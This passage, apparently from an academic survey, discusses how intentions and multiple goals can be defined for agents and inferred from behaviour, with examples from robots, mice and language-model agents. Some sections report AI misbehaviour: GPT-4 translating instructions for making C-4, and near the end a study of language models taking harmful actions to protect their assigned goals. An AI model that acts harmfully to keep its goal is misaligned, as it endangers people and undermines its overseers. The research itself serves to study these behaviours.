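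Ward and colleagues avoid both faults by having the analyst guarantee an outcome only in certain *settings*, where a setting fixes everything that depends on chance. The set of settings must also be as small as possible. In their example, a spy sends signals to lure enemy submarines into a minefield. If a submarine receives the signal and goes there, the spy intentionally caused it to. If it never receives the signal and picks the minefield at random, the spy didn't intentionally cause that, because the submarine would have gone there whatever he did. Ward and colleagues prove that an agent can intentionally cause only what its decision does cause, according to its own model of the world.

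This definition leads to the same conclusion as McCann's about the video-game player. Playing both games gives him a 0.42 chance of the reward. Suppose he played only the second game, but target 1 were still hit in the settings where he would have hit it by playing both, which have a probability of 0.21. His chance of the reward would then be 0.3 + 0.21 = 0.51. This is higher than 0.42, so target 1 meets the definition, and so does target 2. He intends to hit each target, but he can't intend to hit both together, because there is no setting in which he hits both.

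Bratman could fairly reply that the definition assumes the point in dispute, because it counts as intended anything the player tries to achieve for the sake of the reward.

### Side effects and the law

*Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* (Ashton, 2021) draws on criminal law to list twelve requirements for a definition of intent. An agent can intend only results it foresees, but those results needn't be likely. An assassin who fires from so far away that he will probably miss still intends to kill. Intention also doesn't depend on success, and anyone who intends an end intends the necessary means. Ashton cites an English case in which a man bribed a mayor in order to expose corruption, and the court found that he had intended to corrupt a public official. None of the twelve requires an agent's intentions to be consistent with each other.

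Ward and colleagues argue that their account meets the requirements they take from Ashton, except that it doesn't count side effects as intended in any sense. Ashton thinks the law needs a sense of intent that includes them. In *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent* (2021), he considers a man who puts a bomb on his own plane to collect the insurance. Suppose the payout is worth 100 to him, going shopping instead is worth 1, and the deaths of the people on board are worth some negative amount k. Planting the bomb is then worth 100 + k. If the payout were certain anyway, shopping would be worth 101 and he would do that instead, so he intends the payout. If the deaths were certain anyway, shopping would be worth only 1 + k and he would still plant the bomb, so he doesn't intend the deaths.

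An English jury can still convict the owner of murder, because it may infer that he intended the deaths if he knew they were virtually certain. Ashton therefore defines *oblique intent*, which covers side effects that the agent thinks are almost certain, either if it acts or if the action achieves its aim. Even if the owner's bomb has only a 1.5 percent chance of exploding, he obliquely intends the deaths, because everyone dies if his plan works. Ashton also doubts whether the calculation behind direct intent always makes sense, because it requires a utility for an insurance payout without an explosion, which can't happen.

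By Ashton's standard, the robot on the direct route obliquely intends to miss its charger, because it never has time to charge after delivering the parcel. This oblique intent reflects the fact that one task prevents the other, but a robot with no interest in charging would have the same oblique intent, so it doesn't show that the robot had charging as a second aim.

In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay (2026) argue that courts use legal intent to assign blame and manage risk, and that it has never been only a description of someone's inner state. If so, a court may have good reason to treat a side effect as intended, but an engineer who wants to know why a machine acted should distinguish side effects from intended effects.

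### An aim the agent gives up

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner give one example in which a man gives up something he wants. He can choose between two jobs, each paying $1,000. One would impress his girlfriend and the other would please his parents. The money has a utility of 5 for him, impressing his girlfriend 3, pleasing his parents 2, and working -1. He takes the job that impresses his girlfriend. Compared with not working, he intends to earn the money and impress her, but compared with taking the other job, he intends only to impress her. Pleasing his parents isn't in either set of intentions, although he cares about it and has chosen not to do it.

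Bratman's basketball player is a simpler case. Suppose finishing the paper is worth 5 to him and playing is worth 3, he can do only one, and he stays in to write. If the paper were certain to get finished anyway, playing would be worth 5 + 3 = 8 and he would play instead, so he intends to finish the paper. He doesn't intend to miss the game, because if he were certain to miss it anyway, he would gain nothing by giving up the paper. So by this definition he has one intention, just as he would if he disliked basketball.

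An analyst can find out whether an agent has another aim by achieving the first one for it. Suppose a co-author finishes a man's paper for him. He will then go to the court if he also wants to play basketball, and find something else to do if he doesn't. Similarly, a robot on the direct route that also aims to charge will head for the charger once a colleague takes its parcel.

The analyst can also measure the second aim against the first. Suppose the co-author will finish the paper with probability q if the player doesn't. Playing is then worth 5q + 3, which is more than 5 when q is above 0.4. If the analyst sees him switch to playing at that point, she can infer that the game is worth 1 − 0.4 = 0.6 times as much to him as the paper.

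However, she has learned only that he would play if he didn't need to write. That would be true whether he intended to do both or wanted to play but had decided against it. To find out which, she would have to look at his other plans.

### Testing behaviour

An observer often doesn't know an agent's utilities or beliefs, so Ward and colleagues give a second definition that needs neither. The analyst guarantees a set of outcomes and checks whether the agent changes its policy. The agent intended those outcomes if it changes its policy and would not have done so had only some of them been guaranteed.

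They prove that both definitions give the same answers for an agent that meets two conditions. It must be *robustly optimal*, meaning it always chooses a best policy after such a change. It must also prefer its original policy to an alternative only when the original is strictly better. A man who carried on writing out of habit after his co-author had finished the paper would fail the second condition, and the test would miss his intention.

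Ward and colleagues applied the behavioural definition to earlier experiments with CoinRun, a video game in which an agent has to reach a coin. Researchers had trained one agent on levels where the coin was always at the far right. When they put the coin directly in front of it, the agent still ran to the end of the level, so Ward and colleagues concluded that it hadn't intended to get the coin. Another agent, trained with coins in many places, stopped heading for the end when the coin was in front of it. Ward and colleagues concluded that this agent did intend to get it.

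They acknowledge that the test on the first agent shows only that the coin wasn't a sufficient reason. Alice would also keep donating if only her tax deduction were guaranteed. An agent that wanted both the coin and the end of the level might behave like the one that ignored the coin. Also, putting a coin in front of an agent makes the coin easy to get but doesn't guarantee it.

Ward and colleagues also demonstrated the method on GPT-4, a 2023 language model, by adding a sentence to the prompt saying that an outcome had already happened. A user who thought he was having a heart attack asked whether to chew aspirin. GPT-4 told him to call for emergency help and not to treat himself. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, GPT-4 advised him to chew the aspirin. The researchers took this as evidence that GPT-4 had intended him to get medical help.

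In another demonstration, the researchers instructed GPT-4 to make the user say "banana". GPT-4 hinted at a yellow fruit. It stopped hinting if the user had already mentioned a banana, but continued if the user had mentioned an apple instead. The researchers then told GPT-4 that the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey", and it steered the user towards "monkey" first. By their definition, GPT-4 intended the user to say "monkey" as a means of getting the user to say "banana".

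The method failed in one case where a user asked GPT-4 to translate a French text that explained how to make the explosive C-4. GPT-4 translated it, but refused to when the user added that he already knew how to make C-4. Applied naively, the definition implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach him to make an explosive.

Ward and colleagues offer two explanations. GPT-4 may not have recognised what the text was about until the user mentioned C-4, in which case it didn't intend to teach him. Alternatively, it may have known from the start, and the added sentence may have changed how it balanced helpfulness against harmlessness, since OpenAI had trained it for both. In that case, the intention may have been real. On either explanation, the added sentence did more than guarantee an outcome. A control prompt could have helped, such as one in which the user says he does *not* know how to make C-4.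 If GPT-4 refused that request too, the mention of C-4 would explain the refusal better than the user's knowledge would.

An analyst looking for a second aim faces the same difficulty. A player who goes to the court after hearing that his co-author has just finished their paper may have wanted a game all day, or he may want one because of the good news.

### Several decisions and many outcomes

Ward and colleagues define intention only for agents that make a single decision, leaving several decisions for later work. The definition still covers choosing a whole policy, because that counts as one decision. For example, if urgency changes which task is worth more, the robot that switches routes for urgent parcels can intend to deliver the parcel in the urgent settings and to charge in the others. But the definition can't describe a real change of mind. If the holidaymaker decides on Paris and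 later switches to London, treating her conduct as one policy makes the switch part of her original choice.

Checking every set of outcomes also takes a lot of computation. Twenty outcomes form more than a million sets, and Ward and colleagues considered a full check infeasible even for CoinRun. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner expect that in practice only a few outcomes matter to an agent, which would make the search manageable. Checking only sets of at most three outcomes would reduce the million sets to 1,350. That limit is enough for Alice, whose reasons come in pairs, but it could miss the intentions of an agent with four separate reasons, each sufficient on its own.

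Some agents learn which actions lead to reward without learning to predict the actions' effects. *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* (2025) argues that such agents can still intend outcomes. For agents that estimate their future reward, it suggests a test based on disappointment, which checks whether the estimate falls when an outcome fails to happen. This test might also overlook an aim that the agent has given up. When a robot takes the direct route, its estimate already accounts for missing the charger, so the estimate needn't fall when the robot misses it.

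*Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) applies Ward and colleagues' definition to the design of an algorithm, counting an outcome as intended if causing it is the reason for the algorithm's structure. On this approach, a robot designed to deliver parcels and keep itself charged could count as having both intentions even when it takes the direct route. That may be the right answer when judging the design, but it doesn't show that charging affected the robot's choice of that route.

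## Inferring several goals from a record of behaviour

An analyst can look for a robot's second aim directly by taking away its parcel and watching where it goes next, but often she has only a record of what the agent did. *Inverse reinforcement learning* is a family of methods for inferring an agent's goals from such a record. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer supplies a *reward function*, which assigns a number to each action in each state, and the agent learns to collect as much reward as it can. In the inverse problem, the analyst knows the behaviour and looks for the reward function. Psychologists use the name *inverse planning* for much the same method when they model how people work out what someone else is trying to do.

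Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, who set out the problem of inferring goals from behaviour in 2000, found that it has too many solutions. For example, if every action earns zero reward, any behaviour is optimal. Many later methods reduce this problem by assuming that the agent chooses better actions more often than worse ones. Under that assumption, an agent with no goals would choose at random, so consistent behaviour is evidence that it has goals.

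### Weighing the robot's possible goals

Suppose an analyst knows the office robot's three routes and their chances of success. She considers three possibilities: the robot cares only about delivering the parcel (A), only about reaching the charger (B), or equally about both. If it cares about one task, the utility of a route is its chance of completing that task. If it cares about both, the utility is the sum of the two chances. For a robot with goal g, she assumes that the probability of choosing route a is

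P(a | g) = exp(5 × U(a, g)) / Σ exp(5 × U(a′, g))

where U is the utility and the sum runs over all three routes. Researchers call such an agent *noisily rational*. The number 5 sets how reliably it picks the best route. With 0 it would choose at random, and with a very large number it would hardly ever make a mistake.

| Goal | Direct | Middle | Charger-first |
|---|---|---|---|
| A only | 0.81 | 0.18 | 0.01 |
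| B only | 0.01 | 0.18 | 0.81 |
| Both | 0.21 | 0.58 | 0.21 |

By Bayes' rule, the probability of a goal given the record is proportional to its prior probability times the probability of the recorded choices given that goal. If the three goals are equally probable beforehand and the robot takes the middle route once, the probability of "both" is 0.58 / (0.58 + 0.18 + 0.18), or about 0.62. If it takes the middle route three times, the probability rises to 0.94.

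This calculation compares one set of goals with another, unlike the test that Cano Córdoba and colleagues designed, which was inconclusive on both tasks for a robot on this route. The analyst can also use the prior to deal with implausible aims such as "both or neither", which scored well on their test. A robot with that aim would take the middle route with probability 0.98, so the aim explains the choice better than "both" does. But if she initially thinks it a thousand times less likely than "both", a few middle choices won't change her mind. Fourteen in a row would, unless she also reconsidered the number 5 because a robot that always takes the middle route is more reliable than she assumed.

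Now suppose the robot takes the direct route twice and the charger-first route twice. If these three goals are the only ones she considers, the analyst will conclude that it cares about both tasks, with a probability of 0.88, because a robot with either single goal would almost never take the other's route. Yet it never took the route that is best for both. She does better to add a fourth possibility, that the robot picks A or B at random before each run and pursues only that. It would then take the direct route with a probability of 0.410, halfway between the figures for A and B, and the charger-first route equally often. The corresponding figure for "both" is 0.212, so over four runs the record favours switching by

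(0.410 / 0.212)⁴ ≈ 14 to 1.

This is weaker evidence of switching than it looks, because it depends on what switching is compared with. A robot with no goals that chose its route at random would produce this record with probability (1/3)⁴, which is also higher than for "both". The record is only 2.3 times as likely under switching as under random choice. The analyst would have a much better case if both parcels on the direct runs were marked urgent and the others weren't. A robot that pursues A when the parcel is urgent and B otherwise would be about 15 times as likely to produce the record as one that switches between them at random. But she would need to think of this rule before looking at the record, because it's easy to find some feature that two of four runs happen to share.

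All these figures depend on the scale of the utilities. If caring about both tasks meant the average of the two chances instead of their sum, the robot would rank the routes the same way, but the differences between them would be half as large, so it would choose its preferred route less reliably. The probability of "both" falls from 0.62 to 0.56 after one middle choice, and from 0.94 to 0.89 after three. The odds in favour of switching drop from 14:1 to 5:1.

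Doubling every utility, which is the same as replacing the 5 with a 10, raises the probability of "both" after one middle choice to 0.89. Replacing the 5 with a 1 gives 0.36, barely above the analyst's initial one third. The size of the utilities would make no difference for an agent that always took its best route. For a noisy agent, it represents how rarely the agent makes mistakes, which the analyst cannot estimate from a single choice.

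### What the models allow to change

The robot makes one choice in each run. In longer records, an agent's goals may change along the way, and the main models differ in how they account for these changes.

Monica Babes and colleagues proposed in 2011 that each *trajectory*, the record of one run from start to finish, has a single goal. Their method starts with a guess at several reward functions and estimates how well each one explains each trajectory. It then refits each reward function, giving most weight to the trajectories it explains well, and repeats both steps until the results stabilize. This general procedure is called *expectation-maximization*. *Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments* (2026) describes a study that used it to sort students into types by their recorded behaviour. Snoswell, Singh and Ye (2021), in *LiMIIRL*, used a related method to find distinct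 driving styles in drivers' GPS records. This kind of model suits runs by different people, or by one agent that chooses its goal before each run, but it can't represent a robot that sets off with the parcel and turns back to charge, because the robot's goal changes during the run.

Inverse planning offers a simple way to allow for changes of goal. In 2009 the psychologists Chris Baker, Rebecca Saxe and Joshua Tenenbaum compared several models with the judgements of people who watched animated figures move through mazes. In one model, the figure has a small probability of changing its goal at each step. Someone using this model to infer the current goal gives less weight to older steps, because the figure may have had a different goal at the time.

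Goals may also change gradually. Ashwood, Jha and Pillow (2022), in *Dynamic Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Characterizing Animal Behavior*, studied mice in a maze and treated an animal's reward as a mixture of a few "goal maps", each of which assigns a value to every place. The weights in the mixture drift over time. An animal might care a lot about water at first and less as it drinks, while its interest in going home grows. For most of the run it has both goals to some extent. *Learning Reusable Behavioral Motifs for Continuous Animal Behavior Modeling* (2025) also recovers rewards whose weights vary over time, but only in settings with a countable set of states.

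*Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation* (Zhu, De La Crompe and colleagues, 2023) assumes instead that an animal has exactly one intention at a time and switches abruptly between intentions. The probability of each switch depends only on the present intention. The method works like that of Babes and colleagues, except that it divides each trajectory into stretches by intention and infers a reward function for each intention.

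In all these models, an agent acts on one reward function at each moment, even if that function is a mixture. In 2009, Christopher Geib and Robert Goldman published a method for inferring plans that allows for an agent carrying out several at once. At each moment, the agent picks its next step from those that any of its plans makes possible. Suppose an observer sees the office robot put a parcel in its basket, load a box of paper onto its trolley and then drive to the parcel's recipient. A switching model would explain this as the robot giving up the parcel for the paper and then returning to the parcel, whereas Geib and Goldman's method allows the robot to have had both goals throughout. Their method is the closest to how BDI agents work, since these agents also keep several intentions and move between them.

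### Mice in a labyrinth

Zhu and colleagues compared abrupt switching with drifting weights, using an existing record of mice in a labyrinth with 127 positions, one of which had water. Two groups of ten mice, one of them short of water, had moved freely in the dark for seven hours. The researchers divided the record into 200 trajectories for the thirsty group and 207 for the other. They fitted the models with one to four intentions and held back a fifth of the trajectories to test how well each model predicted them.

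The switching model predicted both groups better. With two intentions, it gave the thirsty mice one policy that led straight to the water, which the researchers labelled "thirsty", and another that led back to the entrance, which they labelled "tired". The first was more probable at the start of a trajectory and the second later on. The mice that had plenty of water also tended to return to the entrance eventually, but their other policy kept them wandering the labyrinth instead of leading them to the water. The difference between the groups is good evidence that the inferred intentions reflect something real about the mice, because the method had no information about which mice were thirsty.

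The evidence that the mice switched abruptly is weaker. Zhu and colleagues also compared the two models on a simulated agent, and their model did better even with a single intention, when there was nothing to switch between. They attribute this to a more accurate way of solving for the reward function, which may also explain some of their model's advantage with the mice. The "thirsty" intention fades gradually in the average over all trajectories, but this doesn't show whether the switches were abrupt, because the average would also fade gradually if each mouse switched abruptly at a different time.

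For a second experiment, Zhu and colleagues used 64 sessions in which nine thirsty mice chose between two spouts, only one of which gave water. After at least 20 trials, once a mouse was choosing correctly 75 percent of the time, the water moved to the other spout. The mouse had to notice and change sides. The researchers described each state by the last three choices and their results, and settled on three intentions:

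- *Exploitation*: the mouse stays with a spout that has just given water and leaves one that hasn't.
- *Disengaged*: it mostly stays after a success, but chooses at random after a failure.
- *Exploration*: it goes to the other spout whatever happened last time.

The mice chose correctly in 74 percent of all trials. They did so in 86 percent of the trials that the model assigned to exploitation, and in 64 and 56 percent of those it assigned to the other two. Exploration rarely lasted more than a few trials and mostly occurred just after the water had moved.

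These are hardly three intentions in Bratman's sense, or in the sense illustrated by the nurse with two job applications. The mouse presumably wants water the whole time and tries the other spout to find out where the water is. Exploration has to count as a separate intention in the model because each way of behaving has its own reward function, and during exploration the reward is for changing sides. An analyst who took the labels literally would see a conflict between getting water and exploring, but the mouse may have only one goal and be unsure how to achieve it.

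### History and the number of goals

More recent models let switching depend on the past. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Switching Rewards and History Dependency* (2025) adds recent history to the description of each state. But remembering just two positions in the labyrinth turns 127 states into 127², or 16,129. *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model* (Sheng, Zhu and Boedecker, 2026) uses a small neural network to summarise the whole run so far and estimate how probable each intention is at the next step.

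Sheng and colleagues first tested their model on a simulated agent that heads for a goal in a five-by-five grid but may give up when it hits barriers. The chance of giving up rises from zero by 0.15 with each barrier, to a maximum of 0.9. The barrier count was hidden from the model, but the model's estimate of the agent's intention followed it closely. They also measured how far the recovered goals were from the true ones. For the intention to give up, their model's error was 5.60, compared with 6.12 for the earlier switching model and 6.74 for a model with one goal. For the original goal, however, the one-goal model did best, with an error of 2.06 compared with 2.40 for theirs.

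For the thirsty mice in the labyrinth, they report an average log-likelihood of -0.65 with three intentions, compared with -0.73 for the 2025 model. These figures correspond to typical probabilities of about 0.52 and 0.48 for the move a mouse actually made. With one intention, their method reached only about 0.42.

The figures are less helpful for deciding how many intentions the mice had. Sheng and colleagues chose three (water, home and exploring), whereas Zhu and colleagues, using a score that penalises extra parameters, had chosen two for the same group of mice. Prediction kept improving, by smaller and smaller amounts, up to six intentions, the most Sheng and colleagues tried.

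Sheng and colleagues had the same problem with a large collection of recordings of a robot arm. Prediction improved with every added intention, without levelling off. They reported four (approaching or leaving an object, gripping it, carrying it and idling) because with five or more, the stretches of recording became too short to name. These four are successive parts of moving one object and don't compete. The researchers take the result to suggest that artificial agents switch between goals too, but any goals in these recordings belonged to the people steering the arm.

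Some methods estimate the number of goals from the data. *Deep Adaptive Multi-Intention Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2021) adds a new reward function when the existing ones don't explain a demonstration well enough. Mone, Oliehoek and Cavalcante Siebert (2026), in *A Behavior-first approach to Multi-Intention Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, group trajectories by how similar the movements are, then infer a reward function for each group. They tested this on five simulated bodies, with 100 demonstrations of each of three or six behaviours. On a score where 1 means a perfect match with the true grouping, their method got 1 on three tasks and 0.84 and 0.78 on the other two. A leading method that needs the number of behaviours in advance got 1 on one of these tasks when given the correct number, three, but 0.58 when given six and 0.42 when given twelve.

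In the task where Mone and colleagues scored 0.84, a jointed arm had to reach one of six targets. Their method found twelve groups, because the arm could reach each target with its elbow bent either way. They regard this as an advantage because it shows what the data contain. But the true reward depended only on how close the fingertip came to the target, so the extra groups are different ways of reaching the same six goals. When they combined the two reward functions for each target, the distance from the true reward fell from 0.71 to 0.54. Counting groups of similar movements can therefore overstate the number of intentions.

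Even when an agent's goals are broadly clear, its behaviour may not determine how specifically to describe them. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, ask whether a mouse that runs to a piece of cheese wants that piece, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. If the mouse only ever meets one piece of cheese, all three descriptions fit its behaviour equally well. The answer affects whether its goals conflict. If there is cheese in one direction and grain in another, a mouse that only wants to stop being hungry has no conflict.

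### A weighted sum and two commitments

So far, an agent that cares about both tasks has been modelled as maximizing their sum, but an analyst can also give the tasks different weights. The weights represent how much of one task the agent would give up for the other. With a weight of 2 on the parcel and 1 on the charger, the office robot slightly prefers the direct route to the middle one. If the analyst sees it take the direct route four times, that record is just three times as likely under "A only" as under these weights, so she can't rule out that the robot also cares about charging.

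If she did find these weights, they would describe a trade-off between the tasks, not two intentions. A robot that intended to do both tasks would rule out the direct route by Bratman's filter, whereas a robot using a weighted sum would still treat that route as an option.

The analyst can improve her inference by adding the goal of completing *both tasks together*, with utility equal to the chance of completing both. That chance is 0.55 on the middle route and zero on the others, so a robot with this goal takes the middle route with probability 0.89. Three middle choices in a row favour the joint goal over the simple sum by about 3.6 to 1, and a single direct choice favours the sum by a similar margin. She can therefore tell from the record whether the robot values completing the tasks only when it completes both.

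A utility still doesn't capture an intention's resistance to reconsideration. If a robot halfway down the corridor ignores a slightly better use of its time, an analyst using inverse reinforcement learning would probably interpret this as a higher value for the two tasks, or as noise. She could get good predictions either way, but she would have mistaken a fact about how the agent plans for one about how much it wants things. She would also miss any commitment that doesn't affect the recorded choices, such as the basketball player's intention to play on a day when he stays in to write.

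### Goals and flaws in planning

Every calculation so far has assumed that the agent is noisily rational. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what an analyst could learn without assuming anything about how well the agent plans. They represent an agent by a reward function R and a *planner* p, which turns a reward function into a policy. The planner contains all the agent's skill and all its biases. A pair of planner and reward function is compatible with the agent's policy π if

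p(R) = π.

Their first result is that any reward function at all is compatible with any policy, given a suitable planner. Suppose the office robot always takes the middle route. Each of these accounts fits:

- It wants to complete both tasks and chooses well.
- It wants to fail at both and always chooses the worst route for that purpose.
- It wants nothing, and its planner produces the middle route whatever the goal.
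- It wants only to take the middle route, and does so.

The second account would remain possible in the noisy version too. A robot that prefers worse routes, with utility −U and −5 in place of 5, has the same choice probabilities as a robot that prefers better routes with utility U, because (−5) × (−U) = 5 × U. Any given record would therefore be equally likely to come from either robot.

More data wouldn't help, because Armstrong and Mindermann already assume the analyst knows what the agent would do in every state, including after an intervention such as taking away its parcel. Tests that intervene on the agent therefore also rely on assumptions about planning.

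One might expect simplicity to decide between the accounts, since a robot that tries to fail and fails at that seems needlessly complicated. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, and argue as follows:

1. Anyone who has a planner and a reward function can compute the policy by applying one to the other. So no compatible pair can be much simpler than the policy itself.
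2. Anyone who has the policy can construct the third and fourth accounts with a few extra instructions. So these are about as simple as a compatible pair can be.
3. An account that matches our own judgements of a person has to specify which of her acts were mistakes and how serious they were. This takes a lot of information that isn't in the policy, so the account is probably more complex.

Reversing both the planner and the reward function, as in the second account, adds only two minus signs, so simplicity can't distinguish a person's goals from their exact opposites either. These results depend on the programming language, since one could invent a language in which the sensible account is the shortest. Armstrong and Mindermann assume a reasonable language. They offer the third step as a conjecture, which is plausible for people because their biases are many and irregular. It is much less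 plausible for the office robot, because "wants both tasks and chooses well" can be written very briefly.

A second goal and a flaw in planning can produce the same behaviour. If the robot's only goal were to deliver the parcel, but it wrongly believed that the recipient's door was shut half the time, it would put the direct route's chance of success at 0.5 and take the middle route, with its chance of 0.6. It would then seem to have charging as a second goal. Or suppose a man sets out for a salad bar but goes into a doughnut shop on the way. He may have changed his goal, or he may have wanted both all along and traded one against the other. He may also have wanted only the salad and given in to temptation, in which case a model with two switching goals would predict his behaviour well but misdescribe his goals.

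Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an analyst needs *normative assumptions* about what counts as a reasonable goal or way of planning, and that she can't derive these from behaviour. The most common is noisy rationality. It works well when mistakes are random, but if someone makes the same mistake every time, the analyst will take it for something he wants. Owain Evans and colleagues therefore built particular biases into the planner, such as looking only a short way ahead or giving too much weight to the immediate future, and inferred the biases together with the preferences. If such a model includes the right bias, it can represent the man at the doughnut shop as having one stable set of preferences, but the analyst may still mistake a bias it leaves out for a goal. Another proposal that Armstrong and Mindermann find promising starts from a noisily rational planner and lets it adapt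 to the agent's systematic mistakes.

People attribute goals to each other all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share the assumptions this requires. In their example, Alice has a poker hand that only one unlikely hand could beat, but her opponent Bob is betting very confidently. She calls. She may want the money and judge from the cards that she will probably win, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing and take his confidence as a sign that he will win. An observer could find out by watching her play a hand in which she knew Bob's cards, or perhaps by examining how she reached her decision. Even if she knew Bob's cards, though, the observer would be assuming that she knows which hand wins and acts accordingly.

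## Whether language model agents have conflicting intentions

When people infer each other's goals, they assume that others plan much as they do. It is less clear that this assumption suits a *language model*, a program trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next. A language model agent is a language model connected to tools, such as a browser or an email account, so that its output has effects outside the conversation. Its apparent goals can come from several places and can conflict. A user may give it a task, the company that deploys it may add rules, and its training may have made it likely to refuse certain requests.

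An agent that acts as though it had two conflicting goals may have two commitments that persist from one situation to the next. A simpler explanation is that it follows an order of priority among its instructions, like a clerk who does whatever the more senior manager asked for. Another is that its choice depends on wording, and it would have chosen differently if the same facts had been described in other words.

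### How much conflict an interpretation can allow

According to *interpretationism*, an agent has beliefs, desires and intentions if attributing them to it explains its behaviour well. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, point out that on this view even very simple creatures might have them, so a language model wouldn't need a humanlike mind. Lederman and Simon Goldstein applied interpretationism to the desires of language models in *What does ChatGPT want?* (2025).

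The best-known interpretationists, Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett, thought that an interpreter has to treat an agent as largely rational. A man who walks to the fridge may want a beer and believe there is one inside, or he may want to avoid beer and believe the fridge is the front door. Both accounts fit what he does, and the interpreter chooses the one that makes more sense of the rest of his behaviour. Treating him as largely rational is a normative assumption of the kind that Armstrong and Mindermann say an analyst needs. Interpretationists also think rationality is a condition for having intentions, so if no interpretation makes an agent's behaviour largely coherent, the agent has no hidden intentions for a better method to find.

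An agent can still have some conflicting intentions. We can say that the basketball player intends both to play and to finish his paper because nearly everything else he does makes sense. He packs his shoes, tells his friends when he will arrive and looks up a reference for his last paragraph. If he also unpacked the shoes, told his friends he had never played basketball and typed random letters into the paper, we would have no reason to attribute either intention to him. There is no exact point at which behavior becomes too incoherent for us to attribute intentions. An interpreter who looks for coherence will usually prefer to explain an apparent conflict as a change of mind or a false belief, and will attribute conflicting intentions only if those explanations fit worse.

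Sensitivity to wording is a serious problem for attributing intentions to a language model. If a model protects its goal under one wording of a question but gives it up under another, saying that the model is committed to the goal does little to predict what it will do.

### Looking for goals inside the model

Other philosophers think that an intention must be an internal state that represents a goal and helps to cause behaviour. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein ask whether language models have internal representations and whether they have dispositions to act. If intentions are internal states, it is easier to accept that they can conflict. A model might contain one state that represents finishing its task and another that represents obeying a rule, just as an agent in Konolige and Pollack's logic can have two incompatible intentions on its list. Both states would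 exist even if the resulting behaviour made little sense.

The two approaches can be combined, since Davidson also thought that reasons cause actions. Rajcic and Søgaard argue that neither approach provides an objective measure of goals. On Dennett's view, attributing goals to a complicated system is one way to predict its behavior, and several accounts of its goals may predict it equally well. A researcher who accepts this can't claim to have measured which goal the system really has.

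Searching for an agent's goals in its internal states raises two problems. First, two systems can pursue the same goal by quite different internal means, and so can a single system at different times. Second, a goal may depend partly on the agent's surroundings. For example, a mouse that has learned to find cheese may represent it only as something yellow, so even a perfect reading of its brain wouldn't show that it was looking for cheese.

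Rajcic and Søgaard also trained up to 1,000 small neural networks, each on one of two sorting tasks. They then trained another program to identify a network's task from its *weights*, the numbers that training adjusts. The program did no better than chance. They conclude that networks don't encode goals directly.

This is weak evidence about language model agents because the networks only sorted points into classes, and training can arrange the weights differently each time, even on the same task. A researcher who studies a single model can instead look at its *activations*, the values it computes while processing an input, and check whether the same pattern recurs whenever the model faces the same situation.

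### The useless key

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) combines behavioural tests of GPT-OSS-20B, a model whose weights OpenAI has published, with a study of the model's activations. The model had to move through mazes on a grid towards a goal square. It received a complete map at every step, so it didn't need to explore or remember what it had seen.

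In one maze, the agent had to fetch a key to open a locked door on the way to the goal. It reached the goal in all 100 runs. The researchers then removed the door, which made the key useless, but the agent still picked it up in 17 percent of runs. About 97 percent of the agent's moves were the best available, but 75 percent of its mistaken moves took it towards the key. Another maze had two equally short paths to the goal, one of which contained a useless key. The agent picked up the key in 67 percent of runs. It reached the goal in 71.4 percent of runs, compared with 75.5 percent when the same maze had no key.

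Arghal and colleagues suggest that the goal in the prompt may conflict with an association from training, because keys usually help players make progress in games. One could call this association a second goal, but the evidence for a conflict is limited. When both paths are equally short, choosing the one with the key adds no moves, so the agent may only be breaking a tie. The extra moves in the maze without a door are better evidence, but the agent may have believed that it needed the key, since its instructions explained the symbols for keys and doors. In that case, it would have had one goal and a false belief about how to reach it.

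Changing the label would help separate these explanations. If the agent ignored the same object when the instructions called it a pebble, its detours depended on the word "key" and what the model associates with it. If it kept collecting keys after being told they were useless, even when this took many extra moves, a second goal would be more plausible.

The researchers also examined what the model represented about the maze by training small networks, called *probes*, to work out from its activations what was on each square. The better type of probe was right about 70 percent of the time. It usually placed the agent and the goal close to their true positions, but was poor at locating walls. On average, 83 percent of the agent's moves were the best available on the map that this probe produced. Of the moves that were mistakes in the real maze, 58 percent were the best available on the probe's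 map.

An agent that moves away from its goal may therefore still be pursuing it, but with a mistaken belief about where things are. The office robot similarly acted on a mistaken belief about how often the recipient's door was shut. But the finding doesn't show that beliefs explain all 58 percent of these mistakes. There are only four possible moves, so some mistakes would match the probe's map by chance. Overall, the agent's moves also fitted the real maze slightly better than they fitted that map.

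On Bratman's account, an agent with two conflicting intentions would be making plans for both, which suggests looking for plans as well as beliefs. Arghal and colleagues trained further probes to predict the agent's next ten moves together. The best probe predicted the next move correctly 42 percent of the time before the model wrote out its reasoning and 66 percent afterwards. It predicted all of the first five moves correctly at most 7 percent of the time, using activations from before the reasoning. Guessing would get all five right about 0.1 percent of the time, so the activations contain some information about later moves, but the probes were far from recovering a plan.

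None of these results shows that the model represented the key as something to reach, because the probes for the map had no category for keys. A probe can also find information that the model doesn't use. When the researchers replaced activations with ones from a maze where the agent or the goal was elsewhere, the model's choice of moves changed only if they did this in every layer at once. They say it is still an open question whether the representations cause the behaviour.

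A more direct test would first check whether a probe that recognises goal squares also responds to useless keys. The researchers could then suppress that response. If the agent stopped making detours but still reached the real goal, this would be good evidence that the detours were caused by an internal state representing the key as a goal.

### The same conflict in different forms

The agent in the maze had little to lose by fetching the key. *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals* (Jaipersaud and Creager, 2026) studies conflicts in which a model can keep its assigned goal only by doing something harmful. It combines 14 goals with 18 harms to make 252 conflicts. Its results come from a single model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which Alibaba released in 2024.

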